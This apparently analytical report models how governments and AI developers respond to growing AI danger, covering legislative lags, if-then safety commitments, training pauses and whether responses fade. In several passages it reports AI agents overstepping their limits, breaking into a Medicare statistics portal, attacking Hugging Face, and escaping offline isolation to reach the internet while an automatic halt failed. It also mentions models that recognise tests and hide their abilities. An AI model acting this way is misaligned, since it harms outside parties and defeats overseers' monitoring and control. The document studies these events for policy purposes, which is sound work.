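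For AI, the most worrying implication is that a moderate law could reduce the pressure for a stronger one while the danger keeps growing. Suppose people want regulation at level 10 and have level 4, so demand for more is 6. A new law brings the level to 9 and demand falls to 1, but six months later the danger has doubled. If people notice and now want level 20, demand rises to 11 and the thermostat works as it should, but if they don't notice, demand stays at 1.

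A safety law could make the danger harder to notice if it prevents small, visible accidents but not a large hidden one, because the small accidents would have changed people's minds. Wlezien also found that people responded to the budgets Congress approved, not to what agencies later spent. If people respond to AI regulation the same way, their demand for more of it will fall when a law passes, before the law has made anyone safer.

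In the small model, an early, partial law can lead to a higher probability of catastrophe than a later, stronger response. If a law at month 12 removes 45 percent of the hazard and satisfies everyone, so that no further response follows, the probability of catastrophe is 32.7 percent. If there is no early law and the pressure instead produces a response that removes 90 percent of the hazard from month 24, the probability is 19.6 percent.

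This does not mean that weak early laws are usually harmful, because the strong law might never have come without the early one either, and the probability would then be 50 percent. Even assuming the early law rules out any further law, waiting is better only if the strong law is more than about 57 percent likely to arrive at month 24. If the strong law follows anyway, having both lowers the probability to 14.7 percent. A forecaster who thinks a law has used up the political will for a stronger one should say how likely the stronger one was.

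### Smooth opinion and jumping institutions

Taken literally, the two accounts predict different government responses to rising concern. The thermostat predicts many small adjustments, while friction predicts no change and then a sudden large one. After a large change, the thermostat predicts less demand for further action, whereas a bandwagon can lead to more action.

Much of the conflict disappears if the two accounts describe different parts of the process, because public opinion can move smoothly while legislatures move in jumps. In that case, public demand builds until it crosses the threshold, a new law satisfies it, and it starts to build again. This fits Wlezien's defence results, since the public reacted in much the same way whether or not he included the years with the largest spending increases.

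The small model shows how this combination changes an estimate. In this case, the public wants a response that grows steadily from nothing to 90 percent of the hazard at month 36, as in the linear response. The government does nothing until its response is a certain distance behind what the public wants, then passes a law that closes the gap completely.

| How far the government falls behind before it acts | When it passes laws | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
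| --- | --- | --- |
| It never falls behind | Continuously | 18.9 |
| 15 percentage points | Every 6 months | 23.5 |
| 30 percentage points | Months 12 and 24 | 28.6 |
| 45 percentage points | Month 18 | 34.0 |

(The last law in each of the lower three rows would come at month 36, too late to help.)

Friction here has much the same effect as a lag about half as long as the time between laws. With laws every 12 months, the result is 28.6 percent, slightly worse than the 26.8 percent for a linear response with a six-month lag.

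All of this assumes that the government only catches up. If the law at month 18 goes straight to full strength, the probability is 12.9 percent instead of 34.0, which is better than the smooth response that the public asked for. So a forecaster who believes in friction could reasonably give a higher or a lower estimate than one who believes in gradual adjustment, depending on whether lurches overshoot. That is exactly what the kurtosis studies can't tell them. (An overshoot also creates demand for loosening the rules, which matters for how long the response lasts.)

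### Congress in September 2026

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten human survival. Within a week, members of Congress were pressing for action, mostly on existing bills. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) and *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describe the main bills, which would affect the government's response function in quite different ways.

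| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Likely effect on the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years | Better information, but fewer state responses |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | A better signal, and perhaps an earlier trigger |
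| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Higher maximum strength and a shorter lag |
| Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch that companies control | Strength that depends on the companies |

The three-year block on state laws could make federal jumps more important. Jones and Baumgartner suggest that federalism should reduce friction, because opponents find it harder to block a policy in many places than in one. If states can't act, pressure that they might have relieved gradually would build up in Washington.

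By mid-September, none of the bills had enough support to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for the kill-switch bill, which a single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible" and would likely remain so in the session after them.

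The September events don't clearly fit either account. Introducing or promoting a bill takes little effort, so a burst of bills after a frightening week would fit both. There was no legislative jump. Roll Call does report Hawley as saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally, which is a small adjustment. In the friction model, that is a partial response to a signal below the threshold, and in the thermostatic model it is an ordinary first step.

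The executive branch had already acted in June, when a Commerce Department order took two Anthropic models offline. That response looks much more like a step than anything in Congress. An agency can act without 60 votes in the Senate, so a forecaster should probably assume an earlier trigger and a shorter lag for the executive branch than for the legislature.

Solender points out that Congress most often cooperates across party lines during crises. The examples are large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, passed by the Congress that followed the COVID-19 outbreak and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. They support the idea that a crisis can lower the threshold for passing laws. They give less reason to expect that those laws will address the crisis, since the gun law had little to do with either one. After an AI disaster, Congress might likewise pass whatever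 bills happened to be ready.

Opinion polls could eventually help to separate the two accounts, but only if pollsters ask for years, in the same words, whether the government is regulating AI too much, too little or about the right amount. That question measures demand in Wlezien's sense, whereas "Should the government regulate AI?" measures the level of regulation people want. Suppose 70 percent say "too little" before a major AI law passes. If the thermostatic model holds and nothing else changes, that share should fall afterward. If it stays at 70 percent, either people now want more regulation than before or they never heard about the law.

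A few years of data can't establish the shape of government responses to AI, and kurtosis is useless for so short a record. The kurtosis of five yearly changes can't exceed 3.25, however extreme one of them is, so even the most sudden AI law imaginable would barely raise it above 3, the value for a normal distribution.

Waiting to see whether Congress acts is only slightly more informative. Suppose, using invented percentages, that friction implies a 10 percent chance of a major AI law each year, that gradual adjustment implies a 40 percent chance of at least a modest one, and that a third possibility is no response at all. Someone who starts with equal confidence in all three and then sees three years without a law should put gradual adjustment at 11 percent, friction at 37 percent and no response at 51 percent. Those three years are strong evidence against gradual adjustment, but they barely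 help distinguish a government that will eventually act abruptly from one that never will. It would take 11 years without a law to shift the odds between those two by a factor of three.

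## How long rules take, counted in capability doublings

After a government decides to act on AI, it still has to write rules and bring them into force, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Legal scholars call this the *pacing problem*, a term that law professor Gary Marchant and colleagues used as the subtitle of a 2011 book. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes it as a classic pattern in which laws always lag behind technology.

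The historian of science David Collingridge explained this pattern as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well. Later the harms are clear, but by then companies and users depend on the technology and resist changes to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares Collingridge's dilemma with forty years of experience, adds a related problem from research on fisheries. When nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can sustain, political pressure favours the optimistic guess. The lag can therefore continue after evidence of harm arrives, as long as the evidence can still be read optimistically.

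### Noticing the danger

The lag is the time it takes to detect a danger, decide to act, pass rules and start applying them. An incident in Australia shows how long detection alone can take. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

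| Days after the breach | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 54 | By this day, OpenAI had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 83 | OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 84 | Government staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 88 | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw |
| 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it |
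| 97 | The prime minister made it public |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days, 83 of which passed before OpenAI sent its email. A faster government would have made little difference, but a duty to report promptly could have saved up to a month. Australia's security agencies never noticed the breach themselves, and an inquiry will examine why, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

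This is one incident, and the agent accessed no personal information. The typical detection lag may well be longer, because breaches that no company looks for don't appear in any timeline. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, more than six months after the breach.

### From proposal to obligation

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of the later steps. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) shows that the member states took until December 2022 to agree on a negotiating position, and the European Parliament until June 2023. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Legal checks, final votes and publication took nearly eight more months, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

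The EU AI Act's obligations began to apply only after it had entered into force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, bans on certain uses applied from February 2025 and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed them when it took effect six days before that date. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. So even a fixed legal deadline can slip by 16 months because the supporting work isn't ready.

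The postponement itself was quick. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. It was in force by 27 July, less than 12 weeks after the deal. The original Act took nearly eight months to get from deal to entry into force. It was longer and more contentious, but some of that time was evidently avoidable. The 2026 deal also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, which applied within seven months.

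California was faster than the EU. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took about 23 months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

### The lags in doublings

Dividing these lags by the capability doubling time converts them into doublings. METR now estimates that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. A reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gets the same figure with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which its author considers too narrow. The table's bracketed ranges use that interval, and its last column uses METR's older estimate of 7 months.

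| Lag | Months | Doublings at 4.3 months | Doublings at 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare breach until the prime minister's office heard | 3.0 | 0.7 (0.6–0.8) | 0.4 |
| EU ban on sexual images, from political agreement to application | 6.8 | 1.6 (1.3–1.8) | 1.0 |
| EU postponement, from proposal to entry into force | 8.3 | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) | 1.2 |
| SB 53, from introduction to entry into force | 11.8 | 2.7 (2.3–3.2) | 1.7 |
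| EU rules for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT's release to application | 32.1 | 7.5 (6.3–8.7) | 4.6 |
| AI Act bans, from proposal to application | 45.4 | 10.6 (8.9–12.3) | 6.5 |
| Stand-alone high-risk rules, from proposal to original date | 63.4 | 14.7 (12.4–17.1) | 9.1 |
| Stand-alone high-risk rules, from proposal to new date | 79.4 | 18.5 (15.6–21.5) | 11.3 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, from proposal to new date | 87.4 | 20.3 (17.1–23.6) | 12.5 |

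(The row on general-purpose models starts with ChatGPT because the original proposal had no section on them. Lawmakers added one after its release in late 2022.)

In the small model, a lag of three doublings was enough to make the step response useless. SB 53 took just under three doublings, and every part of the original AI Act took far more. Most of these counts also understate the full lag, because they start with a proposal and leave out the time it took someone to notice the problem.

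The counts for the longer periods are too high because progress was slower when those periods began. With a doubling time of 7 months until the end of 2023 and 4.3 months after that, the rules for general-purpose models took 6.3 doublings instead of 7.5. Even so, the first models subject to the rules could handle tasks about 80 times as long as the models that prompted the rules could.

### Why the count depends on the measure

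METR's two doubling times come from different periods. *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains that the 7-month figure was the long-run trend, and that METR had already suspected a speed-up in 2024 but had only six data points for it. The 4.3-month figure mostly describes 2024 and 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) on a separate benchmark, so the faster figure doesn't depend on METR's tasks alone. Neither benchmark shows how fast AI is improving at the end of 2026, partly because the newest models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

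As ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed, the level of capability is much less certain than its growth. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often causes an error of a factor of two in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, more than the whole lag of SB 53. WeirdML's estimate for the same model is 38 hours. An error that affects all models equally would change the date when a law is triggered, but not the number of doublings in the table.

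Hazard also need not double each time capability does. If hazard grew with the square root of the time horizon, the 2.7 doublings of capability during SB 53's passage would be only 1.4 doublings of hazard. If it grew with the square, they would be 5.5. If danger began at a single sharp threshold, the number of doublings wouldn't matter. The table is therefore evidence about how far a rule will lag behind the technology, and a forecaster has to add an assumption about how hazard depends on capability.

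### Does law always lag?

*Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that Collingridge was too pessimistic. Regulation often starts late and then catches up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, but as a harmful activity grows, it becomes easier to win the argument for controlling it. Three kinds of risk have gone comparatively well:

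- New technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as known pollutants.
- Complex systems with precaution built into equipment, training and routine, such as nuclear power and civil aviation.
- Risks from scientific research itself, before anyone deploys the results.

The kinds that have gone badly sound more like frontier AI. They involve newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend on how people react to an innovation, and broad capabilities that are hard to define. AI does share one advantage with nuclear power, since a few organisations control the most dangerous systems. The more serious problem with taking comfort from the record is that catching up works only if the damage is gradual and reversible, as the article points out. The harm from dirty cars stayed tolerable for decades while governments responded.

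Governments can also shorten the lag by using emergency powers to skip legislation, as the Commerce Department did in its order to Anthropic. But these powers don't speed up detection, so none could have helped the prime minister during the first 92 days of the Medicare case.

Legislatures can also delegate details to an agency. The AI Act lets the European Commission change some of its provisions, including the thresholds for models with "systemic risk", by *delegated act*. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. That is 0.7 to 1.4 doublings, plus the time to draft the change. But delegation can take longer than passing the whole AI Act did. In the United States, a 2022 law required an agency to define which cyber incidents companies must report, and there was still no settled definition four years later (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance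 of Frontier AI*).

A rule can also apply automatically to each new model that meets its conditions. SB 53 does this for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. But the threshold stays fixed while developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. A legislature could write a schedule into the law, such as halving the threshold every year, but the schedule would rely on a forecast of AI progress that might be wrong.

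Deadlines are another automatic mechanism, and their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. Khan describes a proposal by OpenAI in which the government would evaluate frontier models before release, but developers could go ahead if the evaluators missed the deadline. Under that rule, there would be no policy response whenever the evaluators fell behind. If release required a finished evaluation, their delay would hold up the model instead.

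Rules that exist before the harm are the clearest counterexample to the claim that law always lags. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) shows that the reporting duty barely covered the attack. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and the attack damaged nothing physical. The duty to report it rests mainly on non-binding guidance that adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages.

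SB 53 has a similar gap. Three of its four incident categories require physical harm to have already happened, so an AI that escaped and attacked another company might not count as an incident. LawAI recommends that the state let its emergency-services office add new categories by regulation, without waiting for another law.

Collingridge's dilemma predicts these cases. Lawmakers who write early rules have to guess what the danger will look like, so a rule that is on time can still respond to the wrong signal. In a response function, such a rule has a short lag but may have a trigger that the real danger never sets off.

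### The case for slow rules

Some of the lag is deliberate. EU lawmakers gave companies two years to prepare for most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the consultations that US agencies must hold before changing binding rules are also meant to take time. Khan argues that these consultations protect against capture. An agency that can rewrite its rules at will is always open to influence from the companies with the most technical expertise, and companies can't plan around rules that keep changing. Acting in the wrong order is also a danger, because if Congress blocked state AI laws before a federal system was working, neither would apply for a time.

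The small model gives a rough estimate of how long it is worth waiting for a better law. Suppose legislators can pass a hasty law that takes effect at month 18, or spend time improving it until it removes 90 percent of the hazard. Waiting for one doubling of the hazard lowers the total risk only if the hasty law would have removed less than 77 percent, and waiting for two doublings only if it would have removed less than 51 percent. A rushed law on a subject that few legislators understand could plausibly remove that little, so a few months of consultation could easily lower the total risk. A delay of seven or more doublings is much harder to justify this way, and the EU's 16-month postponement happened because the standards were late, not because anyone planned to write better rules.

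## Developers' if-then commitments as step responses

AI companies can respond much faster than legislatures because they can change their own conduct overnight. Their if-then commitments are also the closest real counterpart to the small model's step response, since each names a trigger and an action in advance.

The idea dates from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state how capable a model their safeguards could handle and stop before exceeding that level. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published that autumn, recommended that developers set thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

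Holden Karnofsky's essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) made the general case for these commitments. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't get that help from it, delaying the model if necessary. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little of developers until then.

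### What the frameworks promise

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Model evaluations and the pace of AI progress | Capability tests and expert assessment | Early-warning tests |
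| Trigger | For example, AI that could replace all of the company's researchers | "High" or "Critical" capability, for instance in cyberattack | "Critical capability levels" |
| Promised action | Listed safeguards and regular risk reports | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Security measures, and a reviewed safety case before release |
| Safety margin | No fixed margin | No fixed margin, but in 2026 OpenAI acted once it could not rule out Critical | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
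| Who decides | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Exception for rivals | Follows its strictest recommendations only if confident that rivals do too | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adopt some measures only if other developers do |

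All three companies make some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI promised not to use its exception lightly and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Even so, one careless release could lead several developers to weaken their safeguards at once, so a forecaster shouldn't treat their commitments as independent protections.

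Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. Any lag would then contain twice as many doublings, so the trigger is met just as lags become more harmful. Anthropic can act when it expects the doubled speed, without waiting to observe it, and how early it acts probably matters more than the exact wording of the threshold.

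### The promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that Anthropic's original policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise in February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

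Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, which means the company dropped the pause, the most demanding action in its policy, before anything had triggered it.

The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. A critic replies in the LessWrong comments that if Anthropic meant the policy to depend on other companies, it could have said so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing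 that would interfere much with its business plans.

The critic is right that, for a forecaster, the change is large. Suppose a developer has a 70 percent chance of keeping an unconditional promise, and each of two rivals has a 50 percent chance of making and keeping a comparable one. If the developer acts only when both rivals do, the chance that it acts falls from 70 to 17.5 percent. When the conditional promise does take effect, though, it covers three developers instead of one.

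Whether a unilateral pause would make the world less safe depends on the kind of pause. In Gan's simulation with a rival that never slows down, a risk ceiling on the leader alone raised global risk, which supports Anthropic's argument. But a 12-month pause with safety work lowered global risk, and the reduction was large if the danger ended when the first country finished.

### What happened when triggers were approached

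The best-known case of a developer acting on a written trigger came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These combined stronger protection against theft of the model with filters to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model required them, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model did.

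The "cannot rule out" standard works as a safety margin. If a developer acts once there is a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, then by the normal-threshold formula it acts 1.28 spreads before the expected crossing date. But the standard doesn't specify a probability, so outsiders can't tell how large the margin is.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. The pause therefore began 25 days earlier than if OpenAI had waited for confirmation, which is about a fifth of METR's 4.3-month doubling time.

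Most of the other responses in 2026 began differently.

| When | What the developer did | What set it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards | Written trigger, with a margin |
| From late July 2026 | OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks | Incident |
| Announced about 1 September 2026 | Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks | Incidents |
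| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | Written trigger, with a margin |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident, then judgement |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models | Apparently judgement |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and cited both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding as background. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the pause to late July, before the finding, and OpenAI later described the pause as following the attack. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

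Anthropic's training pause followed two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its November pause is harder to classify. Chief executive Dario Amodei said it would let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a written trigger may have contributed, because the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy (cited in Techkoll, 2026, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*).

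The written triggers led to stronger safeguards and a partial slowdown, while the broadest halts followed incidents or developers' own judgement. A forecaster who assumes that developers respond only to capability triggers would miss most of what they did in 2026. But halting after an incident offers no protection if the first serious incident is irreversible.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the written triggers. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, and its framework requires safeguards during development only at Critical. If the research model belonged in the same tier, it could attack another company without triggering those safeguards.

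### From alert to halt

The September incident is a rare measurement of a developer's lag. An agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the system that should have stopped the run automatically had failed. Under a rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier, staff were supposed to pause any such activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, and they missed that deadline by about two hours.

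OpenAI has since built a central halt system, described in *Control Room*, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. If the halt system goes down, the models stop too. That default is safer than the one in OpenAI's proposal for government testing, under which developers could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline.

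The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the model, so they exclude the time spent detecting the problem and deciding what to do. Those steps took much longer in July. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI began handling a related outage as a security incident on 5 July, but Kahn reports that it did not discover the agents attacking Hugging Face until 20 July. Stopping the model a few hours faster once the decision was made would have made little difference.

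In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. Development would then stop by default until someone made a convincing argument for safety, whereas an if-then commitment lets it continue until a test finds danger. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, it may stop training or withhold the model. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the stricter rule is already in effect.

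A safety case can also be wrong. OpenAI's case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and the monitors noticed. If a case depends on five independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent.

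### A blurred and weaker step

In the small model, the step response removes 90 percent of the hazard from month 18. A commitment does that only if a test detects the capability, the company complies and the safeguard works. Suppose the test succeeds 80 percent of the time, the company complies 70 percent of the time, and the safeguard removes 90 percent of the hazard. On average, the commitment then removes

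$$0.8\times0.7\times0.9=0.504$$

of the hazard after month 18, or about half.

If it removed exactly that share every time, the probability of catastrophe would be 31.8 percent. But here the commitment fails completely 44 percent of the time and works as intended otherwise, so the probability is

$$0.56\times12.9\%+0.44\times50\%=29.2\%.$$

Both results are more than twice the 12.9 percent for a commitment that always works.

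The effect of a 0.8 detection rate depends on whether the test's errors repeat. If the errors are independent, a second test catches most of what the first one missed, so the expected response rises in a few steps instead of one. With certain compliance and a test every three months, the probability of catastrophe is then 13.7 percent. It is 20.4 percent if every later test also misses a model that the first test missed. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities would produce such repeated errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

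Multiplying the three rates also assumes that they are independent. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be calm or racing, and the averages are the same as before, but the safeguard's 0.9 is now the chance that it works completely.

| | Calm | Racing | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test detects the capability | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Company complies | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Safeguard works | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
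| All three | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The average chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.56, because good tests, compliance and good safeguards tend to occur together. But failures are concentrated in the race, where the danger is probably greatest, as in the earlier example of a slow and a fast world. If the chance of catastrophe without a working commitment is 10 percent in the calm case and 50 percent in the race, the true risk is 19.6 percent, while multiplying the averages gives 14.9 percent.

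In the July attack, a single weak point defeated two barriers, which shows that shared causes of failure are a practical problem. The agents used one internal service for software components both to reach the internet and to exchange messages with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

Of the three rates, compliance is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted when they approached a written trigger, but two successes in a row would happen 49 percent of the time even if the true compliance rate were 0.7. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from its new security standards and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Still, neither case required a long halt, and a commitment to stop for a year while rivals continued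 would be a much harder test.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, and a risk threshold specifies how much danger is acceptable, for example a 1 percent chance of a given disaster per year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled but think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

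In the small model, a tenfold error in estimated risk equals 3.3 doublings of the hazard, or about 20 months, compared with about seven months for the error in measured capability. A response meant for month 18 could then come before the 36-month period starts or after it ends. Even a tenfold error is an optimistic assumption, given how much experts disagree. The same problem would affect the legal risk caps that the AI Futures Project proposes.

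However, risk depends on more than capability. A risk assessment could have identified the weak isolation of OpenAI's research model even though the model was probably below the Critical level. Anthropic has moved toward assessing risk, with reports that weigh a model's risks against its benefits and a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

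The main advantage of a fixed capability trigger is that outsiders can predict how the developer will respond and check whether it does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

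The triggers leave room for judgment. OpenAI's Critical level refers to attacks on "many" well-protected systems without giving a number. Astra scored 100 percent on one public test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent security flaws and also relied on experts. A developer can therefore influence the result through its choice of tests and experts, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

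Developers can also change the threshold or the promised action. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed the security requirement to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders, so the activation met a written standard that had become easier to meet. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes it harder for a developer to break its promise quietly, but not much harder to replace the promise before a trigger is reached.

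## Whether responses last, fade or only tighten

No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it. A response can also weaken after it has begun, so a forecaster has to make an assumption about that too. The step response in the small model behaves as a ratchet, staying at full strength until month 36, and the estimate of 12.9 percent depends on that. Under *decay*, a response weakens over time, even if the danger is growing. Under hysteresis, a response ends only after the signal has dropped well below the level that triggered it.

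### A response that fades between incidents

Suppose that each incident brings the response back to its maximum strength, and that it then fades exponentially at rate $d$. If incidents happen at random, at an average rate of $r$, the time since the last one has the density $re^{-rt}$. The average strength, as a share of the maximum, is therefore

$$\int_0^\infty re^{-rt}\,e^{-dt}\,dt=\frac{r}{r+d}.$$

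The middle two columns of the table assume one incident a year. The last column uses the small model again, with a single incident at month 18.

| Half-life of the response | Average strength (percent of maximum) | Time spent below a quarter of the maximum (percent) | Probability of catastrophe in the small model (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 42 | 37 | 41.0 |
| One year | 59 | 14 | 33.2 |
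| Two years | 74 | 2 | 25.6 |
| Never fades (ratchet) | 100 | 0 | 12.9 |

The average depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $d$, so a safety law that prevented half the incidents would weaken the response as much as halving its half-life.

An average of 59 percent is less protective than it sounds because random incidents sometimes leave long gaps, and capability keeps growing during them. For example, a response might remove 90 percent of the hazard just after an incident and have a half-life of one year, while the hazard doubles every six months. After two years without an incident, the unchecked hazard is 16 times as high and the response removes only 22.5 percent of it. The hazard that gets past the response is then 124 times what it was just after the incident. With a ratchet, the response would still remove 90 percent, and the remaining hazard would be 16 times what it was.

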